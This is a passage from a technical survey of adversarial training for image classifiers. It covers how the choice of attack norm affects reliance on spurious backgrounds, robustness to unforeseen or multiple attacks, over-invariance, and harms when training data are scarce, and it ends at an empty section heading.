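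A small budget also sacrifices other benefits. The budgets that worked best on CIFAR-10-C are an eighth and a fifth of those RobustBench uses, so they train the network against much weaker attacks. They may also be too small to produce the gains on drawings found in ARES-Bench. Kireev's standard network and the two adversarially trained networks all scored 33.2% on the ImageNet-R pictures in ImageNet-100 categories.

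## Backgrounds and other misleading cues: when adversarial training increases reliance on them

Some shifts put an object somewhere unusual, such as an otter on dry land, without degrading the object itself as noise or fog would. A network that recognises otters partly by the water around them will make more mistakes on such images. Adversarial training can make networks depend more on such cues, particularly when the training attacks use the ℓ2 norm. It can also reduce this dependence when the cue is faint enough for the attack to erase.

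### Core and spurious features

A core feature determines the label, while a spurious feature is only correlated with it in the training data. The usual example is Waterbirds, a dataset of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, so the bird is the core feature and the background is the spurious one. In 95% of the training images, waterbirds appear over water and landbirds over land. In the other 5%, called the minority group, the backgrounds are swapped.

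A classifier that used only backgrounds would get 95% of the training images right and every minority image wrong. Half of the test images belong to the minority group, so its test accuracy would be 50%. Average accuracy on data like the training set hides this failure, so researchers also report accuracy on the worst group. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) used a version of Waterbirds with a second planted cue. Standard training reached 98.9% accuracy on images with the same mix of cues as the training data, but 66.5% on the worst group.

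### What an attack adds to the error

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, argued that adversarial training often increases a model's reliance on spurious features, starting with a proof for linear regression. Several researchers had previously argued that networks are vulnerable to attack because they rely on such features, which would imply that adversarial training should reduce that reliance.

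The model predicts a number Y by multiplying each feature in X by a weight in θ and adding up the results. An attacker may add a change δ whose ℓp norm is at most ε. The worst squared error is then

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\big(Y-\langle X+\delta,\theta\rangle\big)^2=\big(|Y-\langle X,\theta\rangle|+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_q\big)^2,\qquad \tfrac1p+\tfrac1q=1$$

The change δ moves the prediction by ⟨δ, θ⟩, whatever the input was. Hölder's inequality limits the size of that movement to ε‖θ‖_q, and some allowed δ reaches the limit. If this δ pushes the prediction towards the correct value, −δ has the same norm and pushes it away. The attacker can therefore always add the full ε‖θ‖_q to the absolute error.

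The quantity ‖θ‖_q is the dual norm of the weights. For an ℓ∞ attack, it is the sum of the absolute weights, which gives the same ε × m × n that Goodfellow and colleagues found for their simple linear model. For an ℓ2 attack, it is the Euclidean length of the weights, and for an ℓ1 attack, it is the largest absolute weight.

When the data follow a normal distribution, the average loss under attack is

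$$\sigma_\theta^2+2\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\varepsilon\,\|\theta\|_q\,\sigma_\theta+\varepsilon^2\|\theta\|_q^2$$

where σ_θ² is the average squared error without an attack. Standard training minimises σ_θ² alone. Adversarial training will accept a larger σ_θ² if the dual norm falls by enough to make up for it.

#### An example with two features

Suppose Y equals the core feature exactly, and a spurious feature has a correlation of 0.9 with the core feature. Both features have mean 0 and variance 1. On clean data, the weights (1, 0) use only the core feature and make no errors, while the weights (0.5, 0.5) use both features equally and have an average squared error of 0.05. The table compares the two sets of weights under attacks with a budget of 1.

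| Attack norm | Dual norm, weights (1, 0) | Dual norm, weights (0.5, 0.5) | Average loss, weights (1, 0) | Average loss, weights (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| ℓ2 | 1 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| ℓ∞ | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.41 |

Using the spurious feature helps against ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks because the attacker must split one perturbation budget between two features. An ℓ2 attacker can move each feature by 0.71, which moves the prediction by 0.5 × 0.71 + 0.5 × 0.71 = 0.71. An ℓ1 attacker can move the features by a total of 1, which moves the prediction by only 0.5. An ℓ∞ attacker can move both features by the full 1, so relying on two features gives no protection.

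A budget of 1 is one standard deviation, which is a strong attack. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, dividing the weight equally no longer lowers the loss (0.30 against 0.25), but moving a little weight to the spurious feature still does. The weights (0.8, 0.2) have a loss of 0.24.

If the two features become uncorrelated in new data, the clean squared error of the weights (0.5, 0.5) rises from 0.05 to 0.5, while the weights (1, 0) still make no errors.

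Moayeri and colleagues computed the best weights for a similar model with two core and three spurious features. Under ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, the spurious features' share of the squared weights grew with the attack budget. Under ℓ∞ attacks, the model did not use the spurious features when the features had similar scales. When the researchers then disturbed the correlations, models with access to all the features consistently degraded more than models restricted to the core ones.

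Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, derived the same formula. They found that training against ℓ2 attacks behaves much like ridge regression, which penalises the squares of the weights, while training against ℓ∞ attacks behaves much like the lasso, which penalises their absolute values and sets many of them to zero. In data on 442 diabetes patients, ℓ∞ adversarial training and the lasso produced almost indistinguishable weights. This supports the contrast in the two-feature example, since ridge regression tends to spread weight over correlated features and the lasso tends to concentrate it.

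#### When ℓ∞ attacks have the same effect

Under ℓ∞ attacks, a spurious feature becomes useful if its scale is larger than the core feature's. Suppose the spurious feature in the example is rescaled so that its values are three times as large. The attacker can still move it by at most 1, which is now only a third of its standard deviation, and the model can get the same contribution from it with a weight of one-sixth instead of one-half. The sum of the weights falls from 1 to 0.67, and the average loss under attack falls from 1.00 to 0.73, so the model now does better with the spurious feature than without it.

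Larger features in a photograph generally take larger pixel changes to alter. An attack that can change each pixel by up to 8/255 might be able to disguise the markings that distinguish two kinds of bird, but not to turn the lake behind them into a forest. A network facing that attack would do better to rely more on the background.

The proof assumes that core and spurious features occupy separate parts of the input, which roughly fits a bird and its background but not an object and its colour. It also covers only the ideal weights for a known distribution, which may differ from those that training finds from a limited sample. Whether deep networks behave the same way has to be tested experimentally.

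### Background tests on twenty networks

Moayeri and colleagues tested 20 adversarially trained ResNets from an earlier project, together with standard versions, all trained on ImageNet. The adversarially trained models included ten ResNet-18s and ten ResNet-50s, each group with five ℓ2 budgets from 0.25 to 5 and five ℓ∞ budgets from 0.5/255 to 8/255. The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ models had similar clean accuracies. For instance, the ResNet-50 with an ℓ2 budget of 3 reached 62.8%, and the one with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 reached 63.9%. Clean accuracy alone is therefore unlikely to explain a difference between the norms.

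The first set of tests used ImageNet-9, which groups part of ImageNet into nine broad classes and swaps the backgrounds. Each new background comes from another picture of the same class in one version and from a random class in the other. The background gap is the difference in accuracy between the two versions. Both contain pasted backgrounds, so the gap measures the effect of a misleading background separately from the effect of pasting.

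Nine of the ten ℓ2 models had a larger background gap than the standard networks. Only five of the ten ℓ∞ models did, which is about what one would expect if ℓ∞ training had no consistent effect on the gap. The ResNet-50 with an ℓ2 budget of 5 lost 18.9% of its accuracy when the backgrounds became random, compared with 9.7% for the standard ResNet-50. That was the largest ℓ2 budget in the set, however, and the network's clean accuracy on ImageNet was only 56.1%, against 75.8% for the standard one.

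The results on Waterbirds were similar. All ten ℓ2 models and six of the ten ℓ∞ models had a larger gap between majority and minority accuracy than the standard network of the same architecture. On both datasets, the gaps mostly grew with the budget.

In the Waterbirds experiment, Moayeri and colleagues kept the ImageNet networks fixed and trained only a new final layer on the bird images. The results show that adversarial training on ImageNet produced features that made it easier for this layer to rely on backgrounds, or harder for it to rely on birds. The experiment did not test adversarial training on Waterbirds itself.

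Another test adds noise either to the object or to the rest of the picture and compares how much accuracy drops. A network that depends mainly on the object should lose more accuracy when the noise covers the object. On RIVAL10, which has ten broad classes, both kinds of adversarial training made networks relatively less sensitive to the object, but on Salient ImageNet-1M, which has all 1,000 ImageNet classes, only ℓ2 training did.

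Moayeri and colleagues conjecture that the scale condition explains the difference. With ten very different classes, an attacker must change a background a lot before it suggests another class. With 1,000 classes, many found in similar settings, a smaller change might be enough, and ℓ∞ training would then be less likely to increase reliance on backgrounds. The explanation is plausible, but they did not measure the scales.

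Tests on Wide-ResNet-50s gave broadly similar results. The network trained with an ℓ2 budget of 5 had a background gap 50% larger than the standard network's, but some ℓ∞ models had smaller gaps. Less accurate networks have less accuracy to lose, which may partly explain the smaller gaps. Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge that their theory explains how ℓ∞ training could ignore a spurious feature, but not how it could reduce reliance below the level of standard training.

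### Why ObjectNet differed from ImageNet-C

On ImageNet-C, a standard test of natural robustness, the same networks' accuracy was a roughly constant fraction of their clean accuracy, with or without adversarial training. On ObjectNet, another standard test, the fraction was lower for the adversarially trained networks.

Moayeri and colleagues attribute this to the backgrounds. Blurring a picture of an otter also blurs the water around it, so corruption damages both the core and spurious features but leaves them correlated. ObjectNet shows household objects against varied backgrounds, where the usual associations no longer hold. A network that relies more on those associations should lose more accuracy on ObjectNet than its clean accuracy would predict.

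Two limitations make the comparison less decisive. ObjectNet also changes rotation and viewpoint, which alter the appearance of the object itself. The ImageNet-C scores covered noise, blur and digital corruptions but excluded weather corruptions such as fog, which is especially hard for adversarially trained networks.

It may also be wrong to expect every model to keep the same fraction of its clean accuracy on ObjectNet. On ImageNet-V2, weaker models keep a smaller fraction even without adversarial training. If the same holds for ObjectNet, some of the extra loss would come from lower clean accuracy. Background reliance is also a weaker explanation for the ObjectNet losses in ARES-Bench, because most of its adversarially trained models used ℓ∞ attacks, which had an inconsistent effect on background reliance.

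#### Evidence from unedited photographs

A follow-up study, *Spuriosity Rankings* (Wang, Moayeri and colleagues, 2022), used ordinary ImageNet photographs rather than pasted backgrounds or new viewpoints. It sorted the photographs by how strongly they showed the spurious cues for their class, so otters in water ranked high and otters on land ranked low. For each of 357 classes, it compared accuracy on the ten highest-ranked and ten lowest-ranked validation images.

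All 89 models in the study were less accurate when the cues were absent, typically by 10 to 30 points. Accuracy with the cues predicted accuracy without them fairly well, but adversarially trained models fell below the trend, so their lower overall accuracy alone does not explain their losses. However, the method used an ℓ2 adversarially trained ResNet-50 to detect the cues, so it may have favoured cues that such networks use.

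The training data seemed to matter more than the training method. The variance of the gap was 3.1 times larger across classes than across models, and models tended to do poorly on the same classes. In five networks, one of them adversarially trained, retraining only the final layer on each class's 100 lowest-ranked training images cut the gap by 10 to 20 points but lowered validation accuracy by one to three points. The networks had evidently learned useful core features but had given them too little weight.

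### Cues that an attack can and cannot erase

If a spurious cue is hard for an attacker to change, relying on it should make a classifier more robust while the cue remains reliable. Moayeri and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by making most images in five classes redder and most images in the other five greener. They then trained ResNet-18s without an adversary and tested them on images with the same colour cue.

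The more consistently the colour matched the class, the more accurate the networks were, both on clean images and under attack. The gain under attack was up to four times the gain on clean images. A cue based on brightness had a similar effect. Some spurious features therefore protect networks against attack.

The colour shift was too large for an attacker with the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 to remove. It raised one colour channel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, about eight times that budget.

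Much fainter cues give the opposite result. In *Better Safe Than Sorry*, Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021) made small changes to CIFAR-10 training images so that each class had its own misleading pattern, but they kept the labels correct. They then tested the networks on unaltered images, which lacked these patterns.

One version added the same faint random pattern to every training image of a class. A ResNet-18 given standard training on these images scored 10.1% on normal test images, no better than guessing, apparently because it had learned little besides the patterns. Adversarial training with a budget of 8/255 reached 84.6%, close to the 85.2% it reached when trained on unaltered images. Across six ways of planting cues, standard training scored between 9% and 61%, and adversarial training between 83% and 87%.

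Tao and colleagues also proved that adversarial training on altered images pushes down an upper limit on the clean loss, without using the clean images, if every altered image is within ε of its original. The original is then one of the images that the attacker could choose, so the worst-case loss around the altered image is at least as large as the loss on the original. The argument fails if the planted cue is larger than the training budget.

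A further experiment used the composite images from *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, in which a handwritten digit sits above a CIFAR-10 picture and either part reveals the label. Standard networks relied entirely on the digit, and randomising it reduced their accuracy to about 49%, close to chance. Adversarial training with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 for the whole image barely helped, with accuracy at 49% to 52%. When Tao and colleagues instead let the attacker change the digit completely but not the picture, accuracy with random digits rose to between 89% and 91%.

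Whether the same training method removed the reliance on the digit depended on the threat model. To use the successful version on natural photographs, a developer would need to know which parts of each image are misleading, and the usual pixel budgets do not separate those parts from the rest.

### When ℓ∞ training reduces reliance on a spurious feature

Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, identified conditions under which training on ℓ∞ attacks can make a classifier rely less on a spurious feature than standard training does. This improvement is impossible in Moayeri's regression model because the core features contain all the available information about Y, so standard training with unlimited data already gives the spurious features no weight. In Wang, Pan and Wang's model, the core feature is noisy, and a standard classifier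 uses both it and the spurious feature.

Each input has a label, +1 or −1, and two features drawn from normal distributions. The core feature's mean always has the same sign as the label. The spurious feature's mean has the same sign as the label in a proportion ζ of the training data and the opposite sign in the rest. A feature's separability measures the distance between its two clusters relative to their spread. The test data are balanced, so the spurious feature doesn't help predict the label there.

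Full adversarial training is difficult to analyse because the attack changes whenever the weights do. Wang, Pan and Wang replaced it with a simpler procedure:

1. Train a linear classifier on clean data.
2. Use its gradients to attack every training example once.
3. Train a new classifier on the altered examples and test it on clean, balanced data.

For linear classifiers, they derived equations for the best weights at the end of this procedure and for the accuracy on each group. The results depend on the bias strength ζ and on which feature is easier to separate.

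A rough calculation shows why. An ℓ∞ attack moves each feature by the same amount against the label, which removes a larger share of a weak signal than of a strong one. The spurious feature's average signal is its mean multiplied by 2ζ − 1, because examples where the feature contradicts the label cancel some of those where it agrees. The table shows the share of each signal that an attack of size 0.1 removes when both features have variance 1.

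| Bias ζ | Core mean | Spurious mean | Average spurious signal | Core signal lost | Spurious signal lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 10% | 25% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 2 | 1.8 | 10% | 6% |
| 0.95 | 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 5% | 11% |

The new classifier tends to shift weight away from the feature that the attack weakened proportionally more. With moderate bias, that is the spurious feature, so the attack helps. With strong bias and a spurious feature that is easier to separate, it is the core feature, so the attack hurts. If the core feature is easier to separate, the attack can help even when the bias is strong. Wang, Pan and Wang found the same patterns.

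An ℓ2 attack moves each feature in proportion to the weight the first classifier gave it. If that classifier relies mainly on the core feature, the attack mostly changes that feature, which can make the spurious feature more predictive by comparison. Wang, Pan and Wang found no consistent improvement from ℓ2 attacks.

Their results fit Moayeri's scale condition, since a spurious feature with widely separated clusters is also hard to disguise with an ℓ∞ attack. They may also help explain why some of the ℓ∞ Wide-ResNets relied less on backgrounds, although nobody has measured the bias or the separability in those cases.

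#### From artificial data to photographs

The evidence for these conditions comes entirely from artificial data. Wang, Pan and Wang trained linear classifiers on inputs of two numbers each, drawn from the distributions their theory assumes. Agreement between the theory and these experiments shows that the equations work, but not that photographs resemble the model. The theoretical results also used a perturbation budget of only 0.01, with feature means between 0.5 and 3.

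The two-stage procedure is a smaller concern. Ordinary adversarial training attacks the current classifier at every step, so if the classifier moves its weight to a new feature, the next step will attack that feature. The proxy never generates attacks against its second classifier. Wang, Pan and Wang repeated the experiments with a fresh attack at every training step and found matching patterns, though they still used linear classifiers and artificial data.

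Applying the theory to photographs requires knowing whether the core or the spurious feature is easier to separate, which Wang, Pan and Wang say is hard to measure. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) offers a partial answer. It estimated how easily a pretrained ResNet-18 could learn different labels, and found that the spurious label was easier to learn than the true one in both Waterbirds and CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits. If easier to learn also means easier to separate, Waterbirds, with its bias of 95%, would be closest to the case in which ℓ∞ training does harm. But ease of learning for a neural network differs from separability in a two-feature model. The network's test accuracy on the two labels also differed by only about one point on Waterbirds and less on CelebA.

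A more direct test would be to train networks adversarially on several versions of Waterbirds with different proportions of mismatched backgrounds. If the theory holds for photographs, ℓ∞ training should reduce reliance on the background when many training images have mismatched backgrounds and increase it when very few do.

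## Attacks that were not in the training set

The choice of norm affects which attacks a network can resist, as well as how much it relies on backgrounds. Adversarial training does not guarantee robustness to changes outside its threat model, and attackers can look for those changes. Some robustness usually carries over to other attacks, but the amount depends on the dataset, the attack and the training budget.

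### Two budgets for the same image

The RobustBench budgets for CIFAR-10, 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2, each allow changes that the other forbids. Whether a change fits within both budgets depends largely on how many colour values it alters.

An attack that spreads an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 evenly over k input values changes each by 0.5/√k. This stays within the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 only if k is more than 254. An ℓ∞ attack that changes more than 254 values by the full 8/255 exceeds the ℓ2 budget. The fast gradient sign method does this because it changes nearly every value by the full amount.

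Training with an ℓ2 budget of 1.74, the length of the largest change that the ℓ∞ budget allows, would cover both attackers. But that budget also lets an attacker turn a black pixel white, which neither original attacker could do, so the network would have to solve a much harder problem.

### When robustness to one norm excludes another

In *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2019) found an extreme failure on MNIST. They trained networks against ℓ∞ attacks with a budget of 0.3, ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 4 (enough to turn 16 black pixels white), or both in alternation. They then tested them with PGD and a new attack of their own. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

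| Training attacks | ℓ∞ PGD | ℓ2 PGD | New ℓ2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 92.5 | 92.8 | 0.0 |
| ℓ2 | 0.4 | 97.0 | 96.6 |
| Both | 82.2 | 73.2 | 18.3 |

A new attack reduced the ℓ∞-trained network's accuracy to zero, although ℓ∞ training had seemed to protect against ℓ2 attacks too when tested with PGD alone. The attack averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the image, which helps it find a direction when the loss is flat around the image itself.

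Tramèr and Boneh (2019) explain in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* why PGD can miss this weakness. Their ℓ∞-trained MNIST network learned to treat every pixel below a threshold as black. Most MNIST pixels are black, and an ℓ∞ attacker cannot raise them past the threshold. An ℓ2 attacker can raise a few of them well past it, but the gradient for each pixel is zero below the threshold, so PGD has no gradient to follow. Random noise pushes some pixels over the threshold, which is probably why Li's attack worked.

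The problem seems less severe on photographs, since Li and colleagues did not see similar results on CIFAR-10. Their ℓ2 budget was also large enough to make visible changes, and with half that budget, accuracy under the attack was 41%.

But better training cannot always remove the conflict. Tramèr and Boneh proved this using Tsipras's task, which has one strong feature and 10,000 weak ones. A classifier that uses only the strong feature withstands the ℓ∞ attack, but an attacker with an ℓ1 budget of 2 can move that feature from 1 to −1, which reduces accuracy to zero.

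A classifier that adds up the weak features has the opposite weakness. The ℓ∞ attack defeats it, but the ℓ1 attack can shift the total by only 2. The total is typically about 200, so accuracy under the ℓ1 attack stays near 97.6%.

Tramèr and Boneh proved that no classifier can average more than 50% accuracy over these two attacks, which is no better than always giving the same answer. If the ℓ∞ attacker reverses the weak features of inputs labelled +1 and the ℓ1 attacker reverses the strong feature of inputs labelled −1, then in both groups the strong feature usually points to +1 and the weak ones lean towards −1. The two groups have the same distribution, so any answer that is right for one group is wrong for the other.

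They proved a nearly identical result for ℓ∞ attacks combined with small rotations and shifts, which can hide the strong feature among the weak ones. Like Tsipras's theorem, these results show that a conflict is possible, but they don't show that one exists in photographs.

### Training against several attacks at once

The obvious remedy is to train on more than one kind of attack. Tramèr and Boneh tried two ways of doing this. The "max" strategy generates an adversarial example of each kind for every image and trains on the one with the highest loss. The "avg" strategy trains on all of them.

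They tested both on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 and an ℓ1 budget of about 7.8. Union accuracy counts an image as correct only if the network withstands every kind of attack on it, while average accuracy is the mean of the accuracies against each kind of attack.

| Training | Union accuracy (%) | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 16.4 | 44.9 |
| ℓ1 only | 53.1 | 60.0 |
| Both, "avg" | 59.4 | 62.5 |
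| Both, "max" | 61.1 | 64.1 |
| Ceiling | 66.2 | 68.6 |

The ceiling is the highest score a single network could reach if it matched the best specialist against each attack and its failures overlapped as much as possible. The "max" strategy came within about five points of this ceiling, and beat ℓ1 training by eight points and ℓ∞ training by almost 45. These scores come from 1,000 test images, so the difference between "max" and "avg" is too small to mean much.

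Results on MNIST were worse. A network trained against ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks reached only 52% accuracy once Tramèr and Boneh added gradient-free attacks. It had learned the same threshold trick, which protected it from ℓ∞ attacks but only hid its weakness to ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks.

Both strategies also need a separate attack for each threat model, so the compute they need grows in proportion to the number of attacks. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) found that both can produce unexpected trade-offs between robustness to different norms, and proposed a single PGD attack that combines all the norms.

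*S2O* (2026) added a new form of regularisation to an existing multi-norm method and reported the best union accuracy so far for a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 under each of two sets of budgets. One set combines 8/255 in ℓ∞, 1.5 in ℓ2 and 12 in ℓ1. Its ℓ2 budget is three times RobustBench's, so the network has to withstand much more than the two standard attackers.

Robustness scores are easy to misread because papers define them differently. *Generalist++* (2025) uses "union" for the average of ℓ∞ and ℓ2 robust accuracy, which can hide a serious weakness. An average would give Tramèr and Boneh's ℓ∞-trained network 44.9% instead of 16.4%.

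#### Combined attacks

Even a network with high union accuracy may fail when an attacker mixes two kinds of change, using part of each budget. For a linear classifier, mixing two norms gives the attacker no advantage, because half of one attack plus half of the other moves the output by the average of their separate effects, which cannot exceed the larger one. Tramèr and Boneh found only a small effect on CIFAR-10, where mixing ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes lowered accuracy from 61.1% to 58.0%.

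Unlike ℓ∞ changes, rotations move the contents of the image to new positions. Combining rotations and shifts with ℓ∞ changes lowered accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10, and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST. Both networks had trained against the two kinds of attack separately.

This experiment is also relevant to whether robust accuracy holds up under a natural shift, since an attacker could wait for an awkward camera angle and then add a small perturbation. Liu and colleagues did not test this in ARES-Bench, where they attacked only unshifted images. The rotation results suggest that attacking shifted images would lower accuracy further, but small rotations are a poor proxy for fog or an unfamiliar setting.

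### Tests with unforeseen attacks

Developers can train only against attacks they know about. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) therefore tested networks on attacks not used in their training. The six attacks were ℓ1 changes, elastic warping, changes to the compressed JPEG version of an image, and artificial fog, snow and striped noise. The attacker adjusts each one to cause errors, for example by choosing the brightness of the snowflakes.

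Raw accuracies would be hard to compare because some attacks are stronger than others. Kang and colleagues divided a network's accuracy by the best accuracy that adversarial training against the same attack had achieved:

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}$$

Here Acc is the network's accuracy under attack A, ATA is the accuracy of the specialist, and the sums run over six attack strengths. A score of 50 means the network is half as accurate under attack as a network trained for that attack.

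The next table shows results for ResNet-50s on 100 ImageNet categories as the ℓ∞ training budget increases. A budget of zero means standard training.

| ℓ∞ training budget | Clean accuracy (%) | ℓ∞ score | Mean score, six unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1/255 | 86.2 | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4/255 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8/255 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16/255 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
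| 32/255 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Adversarial training at moderate budgets tripled the score on unforeseen attacks, so a good deal of robustness carried over. That score fell when the training budget rose beyond 8/255, while the ℓ∞ score kept rising until 16/255. Kang and colleagues concluded that strong ℓ∞ training fits the network to one kind of change at the expense of others. Lower clean accuracy explains part of the drop but probably not all, because clean accuracy fell by about a sixth between budgets of 4/255 and 32/255, while the unforeseen score fell by a quarter.

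Training against ℓ2 attacks did better, with a best score of 50.7. It helped substantially against every unforeseen attack except fog. Fog is also the corruption that hurts adversarially trained networks most when there is no attacker. Training on ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks together took twice the computation and raised the best score only to 50.9.

#### A larger set of attacks

In a 2023 revision of the paper, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues designed 18 new attacks and selected eight for a benchmark on the full ImageNet. The benchmark includes new versions of the JPEG, snow and striped-noise attacks, as well as Kaleidoscope, which overlays coloured polygons on the image. The main score is now the average accuracy under the eight attacks. All figures in the table are percentages.

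| Network | Clean | ℓ∞ attack, 4/255 | Average of eight | JPEG | Kaleidoscope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 76.1 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-50, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 54.5 | 38.9 | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.7 |
| ResNet-50, ℓ2 budget 5 | 56.1 | 34.1 | 13.9 | 39.7 | 0.3 |
| ViT-base, ℓ∞ budget 4/255 | 76.8 | 57.1 | 25.8 | 52.6 | 8.1 |
| DINOv2 ViT-large, no adversary | 86.1 | 15.3 | 27.7 | 14.3 | 46.2 |

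Kaufmann and colleagues recommend ℓ2 training as the stronger baseline, but its lead among these ResNet-50s comes entirely from the JPEG attack. Without that attack, the ℓ∞ network averages 10.4% and the ℓ2 network 10.2%.

The top of the ranking depends just as much on which attacks are in the test. DINOv2, a large transformer pre-trained on unlabelled images, had the highest score without any adversarial training, so adversarial training is clearly not the only way to gain some resistance to unforeseen attacks. But without Kaleidoscope, DINOv2 averages 25.1% and the smaller adversarially trained ViT averages 28.3%.

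Adding variety to adversarial training helped on the CIFAR-10 version of the benchmark. Combining ℓ∞ training at 4/255 with PixMix, a data-augmentation method, raised the score from 37.3% to 45.1% and clean accuracy from 89.3% to 91.4%. A network trained against several norms scored 51.1%, compared with 45.8% for the same architecture trained against ℓ2 attacks. Multi-norm training can therefore help against attacks outside its threat models. (Kaufmann and colleagues also quote a single-norm baseline of 21.4% for the multi-norm comparison, which does not match their table.)

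### Ignoring changes that matter

When a network fails on changes outside the threat model it was trained on, researchers can enlarge the threat model to include them. But a large enough perturbation budget also includes changes that alter the correct answer, and adversarial training teaches the network to ignore those too.

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated this on MNIST. In one example, changing 20 pixels turns a 3 into a 5, but an overly robust network still classifies the image as a 3. This is the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example, in which the network's answer changes but the correct answer doesn't.

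Tramèr and colleagues generated such images automatically by finding the nearest training image of another digit, after small rotations and shifts, and moving the original towards it as far as the budget allowed. They also edited 50 images by hand. Forty people then labelled the results. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4, people saw a different digit in 37% of the automatic examples and 88% of the handmade ones.

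They used these images to test a network with a mathematical guarantee of at least 87% accuracy on the MNIST test set under any ℓ∞ change of up to 0.4. The network gave the original label for 96% of the automatically generated examples, but it agreed with the human labels on only 63% of them. On the handmade examples, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The guarantee was mathematically correct, but it relied on the assumption that no change within the limit could alter the right answer.

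On examples that people relabelled after changes of up to 0.3, an undefended network agreed with the new labels 33% of the time, while an ℓ∞-trained network never did. Smaller budgets reduce the problem but do not remove it, since networks trained with budgets below 0.1 were also more vulnerable than the undefended one.

No choice of budget fixes this if the norm does not match human judgement. Suppose the nearest image that people would label differently is at distance 0.3 from the original, while another image that keeps the original label is at distance 0.5. A budget below 0.3 leaves the second image unprotected, while a larger one requires the model to mislabel the first. Tramèr and colleagues proved that finding a distance measure without this problem is as hard as solving the classification task, because anyone who had one could classify a new image by finding its nearest labelled neighbour.

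These results also weaken the case for measuring the distance between classes from a dataset. Yang and colleagues found that the closest MNIST training images with different labels were 0.737 apart, yet people can turn an image into a different digit by changing it by only 0.3 or 0.4. MNIST contains only tidy, centred digits, so its test set lacks such images and ordinary evaluation does not penalise a network for getting them wrong. These examples do not contradict the theorem at Yang's perturbation budget of 0.1, because they require larger changes.

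The evidence for photographs is more limited. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which ℓ∞ changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10, and another case in which a change of 16/255 made a cat resemble a shower-curtain print. The usual budgets of 8/255 and 4/255 are well below this. The danger is greater for developers who respond to new attacks by training with larger and larger budgets. Training on rotated and shifted digits made networks' labels match people's more often, but networks trained with large budgets still did worse than the undefended network.

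### Too few examples of the right attack

*Why Adversarial Training Can Hurt Robust Accuracy* (Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang, 2023) showed that when training data are scarce, adversarial training can lower accuracy even under the same attack used in training. This result concerns attacks that remove information about the object without changing the correct label, such as a shadow on a bird or a sticker covering part of a road sign.

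Their proof concerns linear classifiers. Suppose one feature is +6 or −6 depending on the label, another 999 features are random noise with variance 1, and there are 50 training examples. The attacker can move the informative feature by up to 4.5 towards the other class. That never changes its sign, so a classifier that used only this feature would make no mistakes. Training, however, chooses the classifier that separates the 50 examples by the widest margin. Its error under attack is

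$$\mathrm{Err}=\Phi\left(-\frac{r/2-\varepsilon_{\mathrm{tr}}}{\tilde\varphi}\right)$$

where r is the distance between the classes (12 here), ε_tr is the training budget, Φ is the normal distribution function, and φ̃ is a positive number that depends on the data and the test attack but not on the training budget. The error therefore rises with every increase in the training budget. By our calculation, standard training gives an error of about 2% under this attack, and adversarial training with a budget of 4.5 gives about 30%.

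The noise features explain the difference. There are so many features and so few examples that random noise alone can separate the training set. Adversarial training shrinks the informative feature from 6 to 1.5 in every example, so the classifier with the widest margin depends more on noise, which is useless on new inputs. The proof requires fewer examples than features.

Clarysse and colleagues found similar behaviour in a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet and then trained on a version of Waterbirds with random backgrounds. The attacker could darken or brighten the bird but not the background. Adversarial training increased errors under this attack when there were fewer than 200 training images and reduced them when there were more. When the attack blurred the bird as if it were moving, training against it harmed the model with 20 images and helped with 50. A 2022 preprint of the paper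 reported the same reversal on subsets of CIFAR-10, where the attacker could cover a two-by-two block of pixels.

In the experiments with 20 images, adversarial training made the network slightly less likely to change its answer under attack, but it caused so many more mistakes on clean images that the loss outweighed the gain in robustness. Raghunathan and colleagues had shown that extra training examples can reduce clean accuracy when data are scarce. Stopping training early did not prevent the extra mistakes, and weaker training attacks worked better than stronger ones. The harm disappeared with larger datasets, so the risk is mostly for developers who adapt a network to a new task with a few dozen images.

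### Updating a defence after deployment

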